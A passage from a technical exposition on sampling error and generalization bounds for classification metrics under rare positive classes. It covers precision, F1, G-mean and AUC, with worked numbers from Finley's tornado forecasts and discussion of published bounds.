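If half of all occasions had tornadoes, a forecaster who always said "tornado" would have an F₁ of 0.667, nearly as high as the 0.697 that Finley would have. At the true frequency, that forecaster's F₁ would be only 0.036. F₁ values from populations with different class proportions are therefore not comparable.

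### Denominators that depend on the classifier

Fixing the labels turns Finley's TPR into an average with fixed weights, but not his precision, because the number of warnings depends on how the weather looked on each occasion. If one more quiet day had looked threatening, he would have issued 101 warnings, and each hit would have counted 1/101 instead of 1/100.

For a single classifier, we can fix the predictions instead of the labels. The k predicted positives are then independent draws from all the cases that the classifier labels positive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with k examples. For Finley's 100 warnings, it bounds the error in precision by 0.136 with 95% confidence. For N classifiers, we can apply the inequality to each one separately and then use the union bound, which gives an error of at most √(ln(2N/δ)/(2k)) for a classifier with k predicted positives.

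The error therefore differs between classifiers and is largest for those that make few positive predictions. If 1,000 classifiers each label five cases positive and have a true precision of 0.5, about 31 of them will be right all five times by luck, so choosing the highest sample precision tends to select a lucky classifier. The same risk arises in drug discovery, where researchers use a model to pick a few compounds from a library for laboratory tests. *Generalization within in silico screening* (Loukas, Kessel and colleagues, 2023) shows that errors become more likely when researchers pick only predicted positives and when the desired property is rare.

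The union bound doesn't cover infinite classes, and the Rademacher argument fails again, because swapping two examples can change different classifiers' denominators by different amounts. Vemuri and Srebro (2020), in *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds*, avoid this by considering classifiers that threshold a score and fixing the number of predicted positives. For each k, the classifier labels the k highest-scoring examples positive. Changing one example can replace at most one member of this group, so it moves precision by at most 1/k, and McDiarmid's inequality applies. Apart from a smaller term for bias, the error for a fixed score is at most

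(1/k)·√(n·ln(4n/δ)/2)

for all k at once. If α = k/n is the share of examples labelled positive, this is of order 1/(α√n), up to a logarithm. The looser bound for the TPR has the same form, with π in place of α. A further theorem covers a whole set of scoring functions and adds a factor that grows with the square root of its VC dimension.

Conditioning gives a tighter bound here too. If no two scores are equal, we can condition on the score of the example ranked k + 1. The k examples above it are then independent draws from all cases with higher scores, so the precision at this cut-off has an error of about √(ln(4n/δ)/(2k)). With 10,000 examples, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, Vemuri and Srebro's bound is 0.32, including the bias term, and the conditional bound is 0.08. Their bound is for a slightly different quantity, the precision at the cut-off that selects 10% of the population rather than at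 the cut-off observed in the sample.

Their warning about extreme thresholds applies to both bounds. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, the most accurate threshold for one of their scores labelled only one example positive, which is too few to estimate precision reliably. They suggest calculating lower confidence limits for precision and for the share of predicted negatives that are correct, then choosing the threshold that maximises the smaller limit.

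### Turning F₁ back into a reweighted loss

The denominator of F₁, 2·TP + FP + FN, is the number of actual positives plus the number of predicted positives. Fixing the labels determines the first number and fixing the predictions determines the second, but neither determines both. However, we can avoid the division by asking whether F₁ is at least some value t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives the condition

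(2 − 2t)·TP − t·FP − t·FN ≥ 0.

The left side is a sum over examples in which each hit contributes 2 − 2t, each error −t, and each true negative 0. These terms don't contain π, unlike the weights that make balanced accuracy decomposable. For Finley's counts, the sum is 0.13 at t = 0.37 and −1.38 at t = 0.38, so his F₁ lies between 0.37 and 0.38.

Because hits and misses add up to the number of positives, the condition limits a weighted error in which each miss has weight 2 − t and each false alarm has weight t. The training methods described earlier use these weights to search for the best F₁. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) prove in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* that this reduction holds for any data set and any set of classifiers. When t equals Finley's F₁, a miss counts as much as 4.4 false alarms, compared with 54 for Youden's J.

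If all classifiers are allowed, the best rule for F₁ labels a case positive when its probability η of being positive is at least half the best achievable F₁. This threshold is unknown in advance because it depends on how well the best classifier performs, whereas the threshold for balanced accuracy is π, which is easy to estimate from the labels.

The same condition gives the sampling error. Let v be a classifier's population F₁ and set t = v. The terms then have mean 0, and the difference between the sample F₁ and v is exactly their sum divided by n₊ + k, where n₊ is the number of positives and k the number of predicted positives. Working out the variance of the terms gives a standard error of about

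√(v·(1 − v)·(2 − v) / (n₊ + k)).

For Finley this is 0.050, less than the 0.070 for his TPR. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the calculation gives a bound of order 1/√(nπ), because n₊ + k is at least n₊.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, published a looser bound. Let r = √(ln(6/δ)/(2n)). If r is less than π/4, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample F₁ of a fixed classifier differs from its population F₁ by less than

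6r / (π − 4r).

For large n this is about 6r/π, which is of order 1/(π√n). The proof replaces each entry of the confusion matrix with its expected value plus or minus a Hoeffding error and then divides, so it doesn't use the small variance of rare events. With π = 0.01, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound requires 368 million examples, whereas the Bernstein argument requires a little over 100,000. At Finley's tornado frequency, the condition on r requires about 116,000 forecasts.

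Ye and colleagues also bound the shortfall of the classifier with the highest sample F₁ in a class of VC dimension d, and this bound depends on π in the same way. They correctly infer that rare classes need more data, but 1/π² exaggerates how much more. They also say that their bounds can't guide model choice in their experiments, because the bounds apply only to large samples.

Rare positives also magnify training errors, as they do for balanced accuracy. Kotłowski and Dembczyński bound the shortfall in F₁ by 2/π times the excess cost-sensitive error, with costs that add up to 1. At π = 0.01 this factor is 200, compared with about 51 for balanced accuracy. The true factor is 2 divided by the sum of the shares of actual and predicted positives, which is at most 2/π and falls to 100 if the classifier labels 1% of cases positive.

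### Population scores and average test scores

For a fixed classifier and a linear rate measure, as explained earlier, the population utility (the score on the whole population) equals the expected test utility (the average score over test sets), as long as both classes are present. For F₁ the two can differ. Suppose a classifier finds half of all positives and has no false positives. Its population F₁ is 2·0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 0.667. In a test set with two positives, it finds none, one or both with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, giving an F₁ of 0 (taking the undefined precision as 0), 0.667 or 1. The average F₁ is 0.583. The average TPR is still 0.5, but F₁ rises more slowly as the TPR increases, so chance variation in the TPR lowers the average F₁. With 20 positives, the average F₁ is about 0.66.

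The classifiers that maximise the two quantities can also differ, but an equivalence theorem by Dembczyński and colleagues shows when the difference disappears. They write a measure as a function of u, the share of all cases that are true positives; v, the share the classifier labels positive; and π, the class proportion. The theorem has three conditions.

- The measure rises with u when v and π stay the same.
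- Small changes in u, v and π change the measure by at most constant multiples of those changes. The constants may depend on π but not on the classifier.
- The probability η(x) has a continuous distribution with a density, so no single value of η accounts for a positive share of cases.

If the test set is large enough, the best classifier for it is then very likely to have nearly the best population score, and the reverse also holds. Dembczyński and colleagues call the second condition "p-Lipschitz". F₁ satisfies it with constants of 2/π, because its denominator can't fall below π.

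Precision, u/v, fails the second condition. Doubling v while u stays the same halves precision, so when v is small, a tiny change in it can have a large effect. Dembczyński and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a distribution that has a small region of certain labels and is overwhelmingly positive elsewhere. To put numbers on this, suppose that one case in 1,000 is certain to be positive and the others are positive with probability 0.9. A classifier that labels only the certain cases positive has a population precision of 1. But about 90% of test sets with 100 cases contain no certain case, and on those sets the classifier labels nothing positive. If we count its precision there as 0, its average precision across test sets is about 0.10, compared with 0.90 for labelling every case positive.

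The adjusted precision u/(v + c), where c is a small positive constant, satisfies the condition. But its Lipschitz constant is of order 1/c, so a "large enough" test set may have to be enormous.

In practice, the choice between the two aims often depends on how good the probability estimates are. A good threshold chosen on labelled validation data is enough to maximise the population score, even if the classifier's scores aren't accurate probabilities. Maximising the expected test score treats the estimates as true, and Dembczyński and colleagues show that errors in them leave a bias that a larger test set doesn't remove. On an email spam data set, recalibrating the probabilities from logistic regression raised F₁ from 0.845 to 0.891, slightly above the 0.884 from a tuned threshold.

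Ye and colleagues found that each aim did better in some settings. In a simulation where the model couldn't represent the true probabilities, tuning a threshold gave an F₁ of 89%, and maximising the expected test score gave 68%. With logistic regression on Reuters news articles, the average F₁ over 90 topics was 36.6% with a tuned threshold and 39.9% when maximising the expected test score. The two were almost equal (75.9% and 75.8%) on the seven topics with at least 100 positives in both the training and test sets, so the gain came from the rarer topics. In another simulation, all the test cases had a probability of being positive below one half, unlike the training cases. A threshold tuned on the training data gave an F₁ of 11%, and maximising the expected test score gave 36%.

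### The steep slope of the G-mean

The G-mean is √(P·N), where P is the true positive rate and N = 1 − FPR is the true negative rate. Conditioning on the labels fixes the denominators of both rates, so they cause no difficulty. The G-mean is harder to analyse because of the unbounded slope mentioned earlier. At P = 0.01 and N = 0.9, for example, a small change in P changes the G-mean by 4.7 times as much.

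General theorems usually exclude such slopes. Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*, list the G-mean among their examples, but their results assume bounded slopes. The G-mean has bounded slopes only if both rates stay above some positive level. If the features in the two classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and some further conditions hold, their method comes within order ln(n)/n of the best possible score.

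Without a limit on the slope of the square root, a direct bound is loose. The square roots of two numbers can differ by as much as the square root of their difference, so an error of 0.01 in P can become an error of 0.1 in the G-mean. With 500 positives, 49,500 negatives and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.27, and halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

This bound doesn't account for the fact that a sample rate varies less when the true rate is close to 0. By the standard Chernoff bound, if the true rate is p, the chance that a sample rate from m examples is at q or further from p on the same side is at most exp(−m·K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins with probabilities q and p. Since K is at least (√q − √p)², √P is within √(ln(4/δ)/n₊) of its sample value, and √N within √(ln(4/δ)/n₋), with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in the G-mean is at most the sum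 of these two amounts, because neither square root exceeds 1. For the same sample, the bound is 0.10, and halving it takes only four times as many examples. The steep slope therefore doesn't make the sample G-mean approach the population value more slowly.

On small test sets, the average G-mean can be well below the population value. If P = 0.1 and N = 1, the population G-mean is 0.316, but the average over test sets with 10 positives is 0.249. About a third of these sets have no true positives and therefore score 0, while a single true positive gives 0.316.

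### AUC and pairs that share examples

Suppose two positives have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives have scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive–negative pairs, so the sample AUC is 0.75. Each example belongs to two pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A sample with 500 positives and 49,500 negatives has almost 25 million pairs, but it contains far less information than 25 million independent comparisons.

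For one scoring function, conditioning on the labels is still enough. Changing one positive example affects only the pairs that contain it, which are a share 1/n₊ of the total, and changing a negative affects a share 1/n₋. McDiarmid's inequality therefore limits the error in AUC to

√((1/n₊ + 1/n₋)·ln(2/δ)/2),

which is also the bound for Youden's J. For the sample above and 95% confidence, it is 0.061. With the expected class counts, 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ becomes 1/(nπ(1 − π)), so the bound is of order 1/√(nπ(1 − π)).

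Choosing among infinitely many scoring functions requires uniform convergence, which is usually proved for sums of independent terms. The ranking error is not such a sum, so Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, treat it as a U-statistic, an average of some function over all pairs in a sample. Their function equals 1 if the two examples have different labels and the score ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

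Four examples, A, B, C and D, form six pairs, which we can arrange into three groups: AB and CD, AC and BD, AD and BC. The two pairs in each group share no example, so they are independent. The average of the three group averages is the average over all six pairs. In general, a U-statistic is an average over many such groups, each with n/2 independent pairs (rounded down). For a whole class of scoring functions, the largest error of this overall average is at most the average of the groups' largest errors. Its expected value is therefore no greater than the expected largest error in a single group, which we can bound with the standard Rademacher argument.

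The resulting bound on the excess ranking error is of order √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension of the set of ranking rules. To get from the ranking error L to AUC, we use

AUC = 1 − L / (2π(1 − π)),

which ignores ties. Dividing by 2π(1 − π) produces the looser dependence on π again. For a single scoring function and the same sample of 50,000, Hoeffding's inequality with 25,000 independent pairs gives an error of 0.43 in AUC, even if π is known, compared with 0.061 from conditioning. Clémençon and colleagues note that an earlier uniform bound for AUC, by Agarwal, Graepel and others, does condition on the labels.

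Grouping also misses an advantage of using all the pairs. Hoeffding showed that a U-statistic's deviation from its mean equals an average of n independent terms, one for each example, plus a remainder whose variance is of order 1/n². For AUC with fixed labels, the term for a positive depends on the share of all negatives it outscores, and the term for a negative depends on the share of all positives that outscore it. In large samples, AUC therefore behaves almost like a linear rate measure, except that each example contributes a share instead of counting as right or wrong. Clémençon and colleagues use this decomposition to prove fast convergence rates when the variance of the single-example terms shrinks along with the excess ranking error.

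A recent result improves the dependence on π for a related problem. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the best AUC that any scoring function could achieve on a task. Their data are soft labels, meaning the probability η(x) for each case instead of a yes-or-no label. If π is known, Hoeffding's inequality for U-statistics gives an error proportional to 1/(π(1 − π)√n). With a version of Bernstein's inequality, they replace 1/(π(1 − π)) by its square root and obtain

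√(ln(2/δ) / (π(1 − π)·n)).

The factor falls from 101 to 10 at π = 0.01, but the new bound has a larger constant. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound falls only from 0.108 to 0.086. At π = 0.001, it falls from 1.07, which is uninformative, to 0.27.

The best achievable balanced error is easier to estimate from soft labels. If π is known, each example contributes a term between 0 and ½, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)), which doesn't depend on π and is 0.003 for 50,000 examples. If π has to be estimated from the same soft labels, Ushio and colleagues' bound again contains the factor 1/√(π(1 − π)), and the bound rises to 0.28 at π = 0.01.
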